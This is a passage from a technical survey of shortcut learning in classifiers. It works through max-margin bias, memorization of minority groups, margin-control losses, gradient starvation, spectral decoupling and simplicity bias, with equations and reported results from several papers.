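1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ v ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1.

If w_min is 1% as long as w_all, v is at least 0.8, so reversing the shortcut on an example lowers its margin by at least 1.6, enough to turn a margin of 1 negative. If the two vectors are equally long, the upper bound on v is zero and the classifier does not rely on the shortcut. Between these two cases the result is less informative, because the lower bound on v is positive only when w_min is less than a quarter as long as w_all.

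To check whether real images have this geometry, Nagarajan and colleagues passed handwritten digits through a layer of random ReLU units, so that a linear classifier had enough dimensions to separate 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The length of the maximum-margin weights grew with the number of training digits. They do not explain this growth, but suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult digits. They then added a two-valued shortcut and reversed it on every test example. The more strongly the shortcut correlated with the label in training, the lower the maximum-margin classifier's test accuracy. Compared with the 300-feature run, this is better evidence that the maximum margin itself can favour a shortcut, because they evaluated the maximum-margin classifier directly, so slow convergence cannot explain the errors.

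They give a similar explanation for a ResNet they trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured line as the shortcut. Its accuracy dropped by at least 10 percentage points when the line's colour no longer matched the class. A ResNet also needs larger weights to fit more of CIFAR-10, as geometric skew requires. But they note that statistical skew probably also affects any network trained by gradient descent.

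Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, compare classifiers by how many examples each has to memorize. Their stable feature is noisy, so a classifier that relies on it must memorize the examples it gets wrong in both groups. A classifier that relies on a cleaner shortcut mainly has to memorize the minority. With enough noise features, the weight vector gets longer as the classifier memorizes more examples, so the maximum-margin solution uses the shortcut if the minority is small enough. They prove that the error on the worst group is then at least two thirds. Small models can't memorize the examples that the shortcut gets wrong, so this analysis helps explain a pattern they also found on two image datasets, where models far larger than necessary to fit the training set had a lower average error but a higher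 error on minority groups.

Their case is less surprising than that of Puli and colleagues because their stable feature is noisy, so the shortcut provides information that the stable feature lacks. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a shortcut and test loss, which implies that some reliance can improve predictions on data like the training data. When the stable feature predicts the label perfectly, the shortcut cannot improve those predictions, and the maximum-margin classifier uses it only because doing so allows shorter weights.

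Comparing weight norms also explains why removing majority examples can work even though reweighting them leaves the maximum-margin solution unchanged. Once the groups are equal in size, the shortcut is wrong as often as it is right, so using it no longer reduces the norm the classifier needs. However, Puli and colleagues point out that a smaller training set is easier to overfit.

### Training for equal margins

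A classifier that uses only the stable feature gives every example the same margin, while one that relies on the shortcut tends to have larger margins on the majority than on the minority. Puli and colleagues therefore propose training for equal margins instead of the largest possible minimum margin. They prove that if there are fewer features than training examples, then with probability 1 any linear classifier that gives every training example the same positive margin b must put weight b on the stable feature and zero on everything else. With n training examples, equal margins impose n equations on fewer than n weights. The stable feature alone satisfies all of them, and the random noise vectors rule out any other solution.

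The argument fails when there are more features than examples, because the classifier can then use the shortcut and still equalize its margins through memorization. In the sketch, the shortcut classifier has a margin of 1 on every training example, because 10,000 noise features are enough to make up any shortfall on 1,000 examples. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal-margin solutions are not unique in this case and that something else, such as weight decay, has to determine which one is learned. But in the sketch, preferring short weights leads to u ≈ 0.95.

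They turned the idea into four *margin-control* losses, which decrease as the margin grows to a threshold and increase beyond it. One applies the logistic loss to m·(1 − σ(m/T)) instead of to the margin m, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and T is a constant. This loss is lowest when m is about 1.28T. Another follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin and its mirror image beyond that. The other two add a penalty on the size of the output f, either λ log(1 + f²) or λf². The version with λf² is *spectral decoupling*, which *Gradient Starvation* introduced for a different reason.

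On the 300-feature dataset, where the theorem on equal margins applies, the margin-control losses brought test accuracy to 100% or nearly 100%, typically within 5,000 epochs. Puli and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 units on 3,000 examples with 100 features. With the logistic loss, its test accuracy was still below 40% after 40,000 epochs, although the training loss was below 10⁻¹⁰. The margin-control losses raised its test accuracy to 100%.

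They then fine-tuned pretrained networks on three standard datasets: Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut for the type of bird; CelebA, where gender is the shortcut for hair colour; and CivilComments, where mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut for whether an online comment is toxic. They chose the settings and the stopping point on validation data, with or without group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs, with the range across the four margin-control losses.

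| Loss and validation data | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with group labels | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Margin control, with group labels | 79.4–82.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 67.8–69.9 |
| Logistic, without group labels | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Margin control, without group labels | 70.3–76.7 | 74.5–78.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

Every margin-control loss did better than the logistic loss on every dataset. The sizes of the gains are uncertain, because there were only two runs each and the logistic loss had a standard deviation of 9.4 points on CelebA. The margin-control losses were also less sensitive to other settings. On CelebA, all of them exceeded 70% for each of eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay, whereas the logistic loss exceeded 60% for only two.

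The theorem does not explain these results, because the networks have far more weights than training examples and could equalize the margins by memorizing. Margin control may help in these networks for a simpler reason. The loss no longer favors ever larger margins on the majority, and it reduces those margins when the shortcut has pushed them past the threshold. This acts against the shortcut from the beginning of training, possibly before the network has memorized the minority.

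### Taking memorization away

If the classifier keeps the shortcut because of memorization, it should rely less on the shortcut when memorization is impossible. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) tests this on a similar dataset with q = 0.1 and a shortcut five times the size of the stable feature. Without the noise features, the classifier learned the shortcut first and got the majority right, then shifted to the stable feature and classified new minority examples correctly too. With the noise features, it also learned the shortcut first, but it then memorized the minority and kept the shortcut.

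They also state a theorem for linear classifiers with vanishing weight decay. As the noise shrinks to zero, accuracy on new examples approaches 100%. If the noise does not shrink and the shortcut is large enough, predictions on new examples follow the shortcut with a probability approaching 1. For the noisy case, they require the number of noise features d to be much larger than log n, which makes any two noise vectors nearly orthogonal. This condition looks too weak, because memorizing k minority examples together creates cross-talk of order √(kd). The cross-talk is small compared with d only if d is much larger than k, which grows in proportion to n when q is fixed.

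Removing the noise changes the data as well as the opportunity to memorize. A cleaner test would keep the noise and draw new examples at every step, so that the classifier never sees the same example twice. In the dataset of Puli and colleagues, a new example's noise vector is as likely to be δ as −δ, so a small weight on any noise feature raises the margin as often as it lowers it. If the noise weights start at zero, their updates cancel on average and they stay at zero apart from random fluctuations. The weights on the shortcut and the stable feature then follow the equations of the four-point dataset.

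With fresh examples, early learning is nearly the same as on a fixed training set, and the loss is the same. But longer training on fresh examples slowly displaces the shortcut, as it does with the four points, whereas on a fixed training set with enough noise it does not fully displace it. Increasing the margin therefore preserves a shortcut only if the classifier can also fit the exceptions with little additional weight norm.

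Between these extremes, the outcome depends on the size of the training set. For a fixed q, the minority grows in proportion to n, and so does the squared weight norm needed to memorize it, 4qn/d. With 10,000 noise features and q = 0.1, this norm is 0.04 for 1,000 examples and reaches 1 for 25,000, at which point the shortcut no longer dominates. The true threshold is probably lower, because the noise vectors overlap heavily once n exceeds d. More passes over the same photographs do not increase this norm, since k and d stay the same.

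The evidence for memorization is more indirect in networks trained on real photographs. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) attributes the gap between high training accuracy and low test accuracy on minority groups to memorization by a small fraction of neurons. *FairDropout* (2025) examined a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA, using 100 minority examples and 100 others. For each example, the experimenters removed the most important neurons one after another until the prediction flipped. Minority examples needed fewer removals, which the experimenters interpret as a sign of memorization. But an example with a small margin would also flip sooner, whether the network memorized it or recognized it by a weakly learned stable feature.

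Bayat and colleagues use predictions on unseen examples to correct the training itself. They train two auxiliary networks on separate halves of the data and use each to predict the half it wasn't trained on. They then calibrate the predicted probabilities and add their logarithms to the main network's outputs during training. If an auxiliary network misclassifies a minority example, this lowers the example's margin and increases its effect on the weight updates, even if the main network has begun to memorize it.

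With group labels available for validation, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA. Part of the CelebA gain may reflect a weak baseline, since Puli and colleagues got 72.8% from ordinary training with different settings. The correction's effect is also likely to fade with longer training, as the effect of loss weights does, because it only shifts each example's margin by a constant. Bayat and colleagues stop training when worst-group validation accuracy stops improving, probably before the margins grow enough to cancel the correction.

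## Gradient starvation when two features both predict the label

If the shortcut agrees with the label on every training example, there are no exceptions to memorize and no minority examples to reduce the network's reliance on it. Suppose the shortcut equals 3y and the stable feature equals y, where y is the label. A linear classifier with weight v on the shortcut and w on the stable feature gives every example the same margin, 3v + w. Each step of gradient descent from zero weights moves (v, w) by a positive multiple of (3, 1), so v is always three times w. Because the shortcut's values are also three times as large, it contributes nine times as much to the output. At a total margin of 5, the shortcut contributes 4.5 and the stable feature 0.5.

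The shortest weight vector with 3v + w = 1 is (0.3, 0.1), which points the same way. Gradient descent therefore moves in the maximum-margin direction from its first step, and longer training scales up both contributions equally, so the shortcut still contributes nine times as much as the other feature. On a test example without the shortcut, the classifier's confidence in the right label rises from 62% when the training margin is 5 to 73% when it is 10. On an example with the shortcut reversed, the margin goes from −4 to −8, so longer training makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label.

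Competition for gradient explains most of the gap between the two features. With very small steps, the total margin reaches 5 when the number of steps times the learning rate is 15.2. If each feature were trained alone for that long, the shortcut would contribute 4.9 to the margin and the stable feature 2.6. When they are trained together, the shortcut contributes 4.5 and the stable feature 0.5.

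The ratio is the same for the logistic loss as for any other loss computed from the outputs, because all examples have the same margin and so the gradient is always along (3, 1). The ratio does depend on the optimizer, and Adam gives a smaller one.

### Frequent features

In the model from which Tachet des Combes and colleagues derived starvation, the features differ in frequency instead of strength. Every example of one class contains feature A, a share p of them also contains feature B, and neither occurs in the other class. They trained a network with one hidden layer, under assumptions that keep the hidden units for the two classes separate, and stopped when it classified every example of the class with confidence 1 − δ. They proved that its confidence on an example containing only B is then at most

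1 / (1 + e^(−p·log((1 − δ)/δ))).

For p = 0.1, a network that is 99% confident on its training examples is at most 61% confident on B alone. Training to 99.99% confidence raises this limit only to 72%.

The bound comes from showing that the weight on B never exceeds p times the weight on A. A linear classifier shows what happens to the ratio after that. Let a and b be the contributions of A and B, both features of size 1, and use the exponential loss. Examples without B have smaller margins, so they pull harder, and they pull only on A. Starting from zero weights,

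a = b + ((1 − p)/p)·(e^b − 1).

For p = 0.1, A contributes 10 times as much as B at the start, 12 times as much when a = 5 and 18 times as much when a = 20. The maximum-margin solution gives B zero weight, because A alone gives every example the same margin with the smallest weight norm. If A is the shortcut and B is a stable feature visible in only a tenth of the photographs, longer training increases relative reliance on the shortcut, even though b keeps growing.

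### Starvation at the optimum

Pezeshki, a co-author of the 2018 paper, later led *Gradient Starvation*, which developed the idea into a theory about networks. The theory approximates the network as linear in its weights near their initial values, which is accurate when the network is very wide. The output on training example i is then φᵢ·θ, where θ is the change in the weights since initialization and φᵢ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at initialization.

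The next step is to stack the vectors yᵢφᵢ as the rows of a matrix and take its singular value decomposition, USVᵀ. This splits the matrix into mutually orthogonal directions in weight space. The theory defines each direction as a feature, with the singular value sⱼ as its strength and the entry uᵢⱼ of U as the amount of feature j in example i. The network's response to feature j is

zⱼ = Σᵢ uᵢⱼ mᵢ,

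the sum of the margins weighted by how much of the feature each example contains.

The loss is the logistic loss plus weight decay:

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

Weight decay keeps the optimum finite. At the optimum, the weights are a sum of the training examples, θ* = (1/λ) Σᵢ αᵢyᵢφᵢ, where the dual variable αᵢ is the familiar force 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)). Substituting this into the margins gives one equation for each example:

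log((1 − αᵢ)/αᵢ) = (1/λ) Σₖ (US²Uᵀ)ᵢₖ αₖ.

The left side is the margin at which an example pulls with force αᵢ. The right side is the margin that all the pulls together produce. At the fixed point the two agree, and the response to feature j is

zⱼ* = (sⱼ²/λ) Σᵢ uᵢⱼ αᵢ.

The examples affect one another through the off-diagonal entries of US²Uᵀ. These are zero if all features have the same strength or if each feature occurs in only one example. Pezeshki and his co-authors analyse a small departure from the second case, with two features that overlap slightly across examples, and simplify the equations by replacing log(1 − α) with −α. Their Theorem 2 states that if s₁ > s₂, then

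dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0.

Making the stronger feature stronger lowers the response to the weaker one. (The paper's definition of starvation prints the same index for the response and the strength, apparently a slip.)

Rewriting the weight decay term makes the theorem easier to understand. At the optimum, ‖θ‖² equals Σⱼ zⱼ²/sⱼ², so a stronger feature produces the same response with a smaller penalty. If the strong feature becomes stronger still, the optimum uses it for more of the margin on the examples that contain both features. Those examples then contribute less to learning the weak feature.

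Theorem 2 describes the optimum of the loss with weight decay. Once the weights reach that optimum, further training with the same loss does not change z₂*, so the theorem predicts more than slow learning early in training. The theory is less informative about how the weights get there, because it analyzes gradient ascent on the dual variables. The paper notes that this may take a different path from gradient descent on the weights, although both end at the same solution.

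The paper illustrates the theorem with two examples and two features, for which U has rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The first feature's strength, s₁, ranges from 2 to 6, while the second's stays at 2. Solving for the optimum at λ = 0.01 gives responses of 6.3 and 0.90 when s₁ = 2, and 9.0 and 0.62 when s₁ = 6, so the ratio rises from 7 to about 15.

Reducing the weight decay λ moves the optimum toward the maximum-margin solution, which undoes the starvation in this case. For s₁ = 6, the ratio is about 11 at λ = 10⁻⁶ and returns to 7 as λ goes to zero. Both examples are support vectors in that limit, so their margins are equal and the responses no longer depend on s₁. If s₁ is 10, however, only one example is a support vector in the limit, and the ratio stays near 19. A feature starved under weight decay therefore may or may not recover as the margin grows, depending on how unequal the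 strengths are.

The theory's features also differ from input features. The columns of U are orthogonal, so two of them can't both have positive entries for every example. In the illustration, the weaker feature agrees with one label and contradicts the other. In the 3-to-1 example, all rows of the matrix are identical, so the theory has a single feature that combines the shortcut and the stable feature. People usually invoke starvation when two input features both predict every label, but Theorem 2 doesn't directly cover that case.

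Other work fills in what happens to gradients during training. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) considers classifiers of tissue slides whose output is the sum of two branches, one using the overall composition of the slide and the other its spatial structure. With the logistic loss, the gradient for the spatial branch is at most

√(mean squared prediction error) × √(mean squared gradient of the branch's output).

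If the composition branch quickly makes the error small, the spatial branch receives little gradient, even if it would be useful. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measured this effect in graph networks that combine several kinds of input. The gradient for the weaker, visual input spiked at first, then fell as the dominant input reduced the shared error. A separate auxiliary loss kept the gradient from fading.

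*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies the term to transformers but describes a different effect. It approximates the loss by a quadratic function that is steep along syntactic directions and shallow along semantic ones, so the syntactic directions dominate the gradient. In a quadratic loss, however, progress along one of these directions does not affect the others. Semantic features would be learned late, but enough further training would learn them fully, whereas more training does not help under starvation as Theorem 2 defines it.

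### The two-moons experiment

*Gradient Starvation* also tests a nonlinear network, with one hidden layer of 500 ReLU units, on points in a plane. The two classes form two crescents, or "moons". When no straight line separates the crescents, the network learns a curved boundary that follows their shape. In a second arrangement, the crescents are shifted slightly so that a straight line fits through a gap of 0.1 between them. The network then separates the classes almost entirely by their horizontal position, with a boundary very close to some of the points.

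The shift hardly changes the data, but it removes the points that a straight boundary would misclassify. Before the shift, these points act as the minority group and keep contributing gradient until the network also uses vertical position. After it, the network can reach a negligible loss using horizontal position alone.

The experimenters then tried to get a curved boundary on the separable data by using longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization, Adam, a different architecture and a different coordinate system, but none of these produced one. Unless otherwise stated, the comparison runs used gradient descent with momentum for 10,000 iterations. The plotted boundaries are averages over ten runs, each with new points and new initial weights.

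This is fairly good evidence that ordinary training settings don't fix the problem, but weaker evidence about the limit of training. The paper mentions longer training only briefly, and 10,000 iterations may be too few when the direction can change as slowly as 1/log t. The runs with weight decay are more direct evidence about the limit, because a loss with weight decay has a finite optimum that training can reach. Neither set of runs identifies the maximum-margin solution for this network, so the straight boundary could be the limit or just one that lasts for a very long time.

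### Penalizing the outputs

The paper's remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces the penalty on the weights with one on the outputs:

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σᵢ f(xᵢ)².

Intuitively, a network can reduce its loss on an example either by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Becoming more confident also increases its outputs on every other example with that feature, which the penalty discourages. The aim is therefore to add the missing feature rather than remove the shortcut. The paper compares this to learning from a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. Learning to follow the arrows does no harm if the student also learns chess.

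In the linearized network, Σᵢ f(xᵢ)² equals Σⱼ zⱼ², so a response costs the same whatever the strength of the feature. The equations for the examples separate, and every training example ends at the same margin m, given by

1/(1 + e^m) = λm.

For λ = 0.1, m is about 1.63. On the separable moons, this penalty produced the curved boundary that the other methods had not.

Whether equal margins remove a shortcut depends on the data. In the four-point dataset, equal margins on the majority and minority require w + a = w − a, so a = 0 and the shortcut disappears. If there are enough noise features to memorize the minority, equal margins no longer force a to be 0. In the 3-to-1 example, the margins are equal from the start, so the penalty has no effect on the ratio. It stops the total margin at 1.63, and the stable feature supplies 0.16 of that.

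The paper reports large gains in less idealized tests. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, colour reversed | 23.7 | 68.4 |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.4 | 83.2 |
| CelebA, average | 94.6 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary images | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial images | 30.1 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial images | 14.3 | 24.9 |

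On the coloured digits, two methods that need training data from two environments with different correlations scored 67.1% and 68.7%, and a network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%. Spectral decoupling came close to all three scores without requiring anyone to identify colour as the shortcut.

This dataset is an odd test of starvation, however, because shape, the stable feature, predicts the training labels less well than colour does. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape can predict at most 75% of them, while colour agrees with the label in 90% of the examples in one training environment and 80% in the other. The ordinary network reached 91.1% training accuracy, more than colour alone allows, so it must have memorized some examples. The penalized network reached only 70.0% and never entered the late phase, so much of its advantage may come from not fitting the training set.

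Switching the penalty on at step 450, about when ordinary overfitting began, gave the best results on the test data. Further training reduced the network's existing reliance on colour, but only after the penalty changed the loss.

The CelebA result depends on a modified penalty, (λ/2)(f − γ)², with separate λ and γ for each class. The experimenters tuned all four numbers for worst-group performance. This penalty sets different target outputs for blond and dark hair, so it can also correct for class imbalance. Group DRO, which uses the group labels during training, reached 87.8%. Puli and colleagues found smaller gains with their margin-control losses, partly because their ordinary network did much better.

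The adversarial tests, which use tiny changes designed to fool the network, suggest that the penalty moves the boundary away from the training images, but they don't involve a known shortcut. *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* applies the method to medical images. As motivation, it cites a skin cancer classifier that had learned to associate surgical margins with melanoma, which raised its false positive rate by 40 percentage points in external validation.

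### Shortcuts without growing margins

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) disputes that growing margins are the main cause of shortcut learning. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. For the linear networks the paper analyses, it is proportional to the inner product of the two inputs.

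Their training data form several round clouds of points. Cloud k contains a share πₖ of the examples and has its centre at μₖ. Large clouds hold the examples that follow the shortcut, and small ones hold the exceptions. If the centres have similar lengths, the directions of the large clouds have the largest eigenvalues of the kernel, so the network learns them first. Lim and colleagues then calculate where training with the squared loss ends. When the centres are at right angles to one another, the weight on the direction of cloud k has size

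πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (σ² + πₖ‖μₖ‖²),

where σ² is the average variance of the points around their centres in any one direction.

If two clouds contain 95% and 5% of the examples, with centres of length 1 and σ² = 0.04, the weights that minimize the squared loss are 0.96 and 0.56. Without the variance, both would be 1, however unequal the clouds. Weight on either cloud's direction adds noise to the prediction for every example but helps only the examples in that cloud, so the optimum puts less weight on the smaller cloud's direction. This calculation doesn't involve a growing margin, because the squared loss has a finite optimum.

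Spectral decoupling has the same problem. Lim and colleagues prove that as the penalty strength λ grows, the ratios between the weights approach those of the squared loss. A strong penalty holds all outputs near zero, where the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to each output has a magnitude of about one half, regardless of the example's margin. The logistic loss then behaves like the squared loss. In a two-dimensional test with a ReLU network, the decision boundary with λ = 1 matched the squared-loss boundary.

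The theorem covers only infinitely strong penalties, whereas the networks on real images used λ = 0.1. It also assumes so many examples that the network can't memorize any of them, and it describes the best linear predictor under the squared loss for the training distribution. Lim and colleagues show that noise can make it better for prediction to rely on the features unequally. This is a separate cause of unequal reliance from the saving in weight norm that Puli and colleagues identified.

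They also trained a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA with the logistic loss, spectral decoupling and the squared loss. For each dataset they defined a "shortcut label". On Waterbirds, for example, this label counts a bird as a waterbird only if it is a waterbird on water. The test predictions on Waterbirds matched the shortcut label about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%, under all three losses. On CelebA, the figures were about 95.3% and 95.1%.

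These small differences are weak evidence because Lim and colleagues defined the shortcut label as the network's majority prediction in each group. The true label is also constant within each group, so it could not match the predictions better than the shortcut label does. Accuracy on Waterbirds is better evidence. Half the birds in the test set have the opposite background, so relying much less on the background should have raised accuracy, but it stayed near 82% with the output penalty. In runs that Lim and colleagues report by group, the network recognized 92.7% of waterbirds on water and only 47.2% of those on land.

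This result conflicts with that of Puli and colleagues, who found that margin control raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 5 to 10 points when group labels were available for validation. Puli and colleagues chose the penalty and the stopping point on validation data, while Lim and colleagues fixed λ at 0.1 and trained for 200 epochs. The benefit may therefore depend on careful tuning or on stopping early. Average accuracy could also hide a modest gain in the worst group. Together, the studies support output penalties as a partial remedy, since even in the better results roughly one in five worst-group examples were misclassified.

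On coloured digits with q = 0.05 and no reported label noise, a small ReLU network's predictions followed colour more than shape only early in training, under all three losses. The network ended at about 92% accuracy on test digits with random colours, compared with over 98% for a network trained on ordinary digits. Training therefore removed much of the early reliance on colour without an output penalty, and adding one made no visible difference.

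The 3-to-1 example is enough to show that margin growth is not the only cause. In that example, the logistic loss, the squared loss and spectral decoupling all give the same 9-to-1 ratio, because the features' strengths determine the direction of every step.

In a network, those strengths depend on the initial weights. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats when 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs had dark fur. The network relied on fur colour when it started from random weights, but mainly on the animal itself when it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes many dogs and cats. The loss was the same in both cases, but pretraining had already made the stable feature easy to use.

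## Neural networks that keep a simple boundary when a better one exists

In the 3-to-1 example, the stable feature still supplied a tenth of the output, but a network with hidden layers can ignore a fully predictive feature. Shah and colleagues showed this in 2020 using datasets in which one feature separates the classes with a single cut and every other feature needs several cuts.

### Slabs and image pairs

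Their main dataset has 50 coordinates, each of which is enough to predict every label. On the first, negative examples lie between −1 and −0.1 and positive examples between 0.1 and 1, so one cut at zero separates them. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five slabs along the axis, so separating them takes four cuts.

Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates the networks relied on by shuffling coordinate values across examples and scoring how well the outputs still ranked positive examples above negative ones (1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Shuffling the simple first coordinate lowered the score to between 0.49 and 0.51 in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, while shuffling the other 49 together left it at 1.00. Even with 249 slab coordinates, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the simple one. Networks trained without the simple coordinate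 learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough data and capacity to learn them.

The image version places a handwritten digit above a photograph from CIFAR-10, with a zero above a car in one class and a one above a truck in the other. For four standard image networks, including ResNet50, shuffling the digits lowered the score to between 0.50 and 0.52, while shuffling the photographs left it at 1.00. A network trained on the photographs alone classified 95.4% of them correctly.

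A network that relies on one coordinate keeps its boundary close to the data. In the 50-coordinate dataset, each coordinate leaves a gap of 0.2 between the classes, so a boundary that uses only the first can be at most 0.1 from the nearest examples. But examples from opposite classes differ by at least 0.2 on all 50 coordinates, so they are at least 1.41 apart, and a boundary halfway between the classes would be 0.71 from the nearest examples.

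Training explicitly for distance did not produce the best boundary. In another dataset, with ten five-slab and ten seven-slab coordinates, the best possible boundary keeps a distance of about 0.62, and the best one that uses only the five-slab coordinates keeps 0.30. Shah and colleagues trained networks for 4,000 epochs on inputs altered to cause misclassification. The networks became robust to alterations of up to 0.25, but used only the five-slab coordinates. With alterations of 0.30 or more, training failed and accuracy stayed at 50%.

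The networks still relied on the simple coordinate when it was sometimes wrong. In a noisy version of the data, a cut on the linear coordinate misclassifies 5% of examples (q = 0.05), while each of 49 seven-slab coordinates is always right. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six networks and kept the best on validation data. These networks fitted 98.4% to 99.9% of the 40,000 training examples, so they memorized most of the roughly 2,000 exceptions. Their test accuracy was only 94% to 95%, and it fell to chance when the linear coordinate was shuffled. They resemble the linear classifier that memorizes the minority, but they also fail to use 49 features that would have classified the exceptions correctly.

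Learning the complex feature first only partly protects a network from relying on a simpler one later. Shah and colleagues trained a network on seven-slab coordinates, replaced an unused one with a linear coordinate, and continued training. The network came to rely on the linear coordinate as well. When they started from a blend of trained and random weights, with the trained weights making up half or less, the network ended up using only the linear coordinate.

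Most of these runs lasted at most 500 epochs and stopped once the training loss fell below 0.01, which corresponds to a typical margin of about 4.6. They therefore ended near the start of the late phase. The networks were also small or of a kind that was standard in 2020. Later work made the theory more precise and tested more conditions. Morwani and colleagues gave a rigorous definition of simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and established it there. Shah and colleagues had found the same preference with four activation functions and three optimizers, but other activation functions can shift it for a time, as in the two-tile experiment in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*

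### Distance and normalized margin

So far, the distances have been distances in input space. Gradient descent increases the normalized margin instead, and the two can favour different boundaries.

For a theorem, Shah and colleagues use a dataset simple enough to compare the two boundaries. The first coordinate equals the label y. The second is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1, with equal probability, for positive ones. The remaining coordinates are noise. The network has k ReLU units, and its output weights stay fixed at ±1/√k.

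The second coordinate receives almost no gradient at first, because positive examples at +1 and −1 pull a unit's weight in opposite directions, and the pulls cancel as long as the unit responds equally to both. Shah and colleagues prove that after a constant number of steps, each unit has a weight of about 2/√k on the first coordinate and a weight smaller by a factor of about √d, up to logarithmic factors, on the second, where d is the number of coordinates.

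The theorem uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), and covers only the early part of training, while every margin m is below 1. But the maximum-margin solution is easy to work out if we ignore the noise, which leaves one negative point at (−1, 0) and two positive points at (1, 1) and (1, −1). Among units with weight vectors of a given length, the one pointing along the first coordinate raises the combined output on the two positive points the most. The shortest weights that give every point a margin of 1 therefore put 2/√k on the first coordinate and nothing on the second. Early training already takes the network close to this solution.

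The straight boundary therefore has the largest normalized margin this network can reach, and increasing the margin further does not make the network use the slab. In input space, however, the straight boundary is at distance 1 from every point, while a bent boundary could keep a distance of 1.12. Shah and colleagues expected a large-margin network to weight both coordinates equally, which is reasonable if margin means distance in input space, but not if it means the normalized margin that gradient descent increases.

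With 49 slab coordinates instead of one, the maximum-margin network might well use some of them. In that case, whether training would find that network depends on the path the weights take.

### Early alignment

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, followed that path from start to finish for a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σₖ aₖ φ(wₖ·x),

where φ is the leaky ReLU, which passes on positive inputs and multiplies negative ones by a constant α between 0 and 1. The weights start very small, and the network trains by gradient flow on the logistic loss.

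At the start all outputs are close to zero, so every example pulls with a force of one half, whatever the other units are doing. Each unit then evolves almost independently:

dwₖ/dt ≈ aₖ ∇G(wₖ), daₖ/dt ≈ G(wₖ), with G(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢ φ(w·xᵢ).

G(w) measures how well the output of a unit with weights w correlates with the labels across the n examples. The units turn toward directions where this correlation is strongest, mostly while their weights are still tiny.

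Lyu and colleagues first consider linearly separable data in which every example x has a counterpart −x with the opposite label. On such data G is linear, and it grows fastest along μ, the average of y·x over the training set. Some units align with μ and get a positive output weight, and the others align with −μ and get a negative one. From then on, a network of any width behaves like one with two units. They prove that if the initial weights are small enough, a network with m units converges to the maximum-margin linear classifier with probability 1 − 2^(−(m−1)).

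On this data, the linear classifier also has the largest normalized margin of any network of this form, because replacing each unit with a pair that has opposite weights makes the network linear without lowering the margin. Some KKT points on such data have curved boundaries and smaller margins, and the general theorems on the late phase don't rule out gradient flow ending at one of them. Early alignment prevents this, so here the bias toward a simple function helps the network reach the largest margin.

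The four-point dataset satisfies the symmetry condition if the two classes are equally large within each group. For B = 10 and q = 0.1, μ has components 1 on the stable feature and 8 on the shortcut, so the units first align almost entirely with the shortcut. The two groups of units eventually turn toward the maximum-margin linear classifier, which ignores the shortcut. Early alignment therefore limits how many different directions the units represent, but those directions can still change, and here the network loses the shortcut just as a linear classifier does.

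### Three added points

The result is fragile. Lyu and colleagues take any linearly separable dataset and add three positive examples. If w* is the unit vector of its maximum-margin linear classifier and w⊥ is a unit vector at right angles to it, the new examples are at

H·w*, ε·w* + K·w⊥ and ε·w* − K·w⊥,

with H and K large and ε small. Gradient flow from small initial weights then converges to a network with a straight boundary and a smaller normalized margin than other networks could reach.

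The example at H·w* pulls so strongly early in training that units with positive output weights align with w*. These units grow faster than those with negative output weights, and in the limit the network acts like a single unit. The other two new examples are very close to its boundary, so they dominate the late phase of training. One pulls the unit toward w⊥ and the other pulls it equally hard toward −w⊥, so the sideways pulls cancel. Only the pull along w* remains, and it makes the unit larger without turning it.

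Adding one unit along w⊥ and another along −w⊥ would give both examples much larger margins. For instance, suppose the original dataset has a positive example at (1, 0) and a negative one at (−1, 0), with α = 0.5, H = 100, K = 1 and ε = 0.01. A single unit along w* has a normalized margin of 0.005. A network with four units, two of them along ±w⊥, can reach about 0.094, nearly 19 times as much. But after early alignment, no unit with a positive output weight points near ±w⊥, and the cancelling forces never turn one in that direction.

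In this case, the margin keeps growing toward a limit well below the largest possible margin. But the theorem concerns carefully placed points, and neither direction is a shortcut in the sense of a feature that might fail on new data. The theorem also requires "sufficiently small" initial weights without giving a practical bound, so it doesn't establish how often the effect occurs under ordinary initialization.

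### XOR-like data and the end of training

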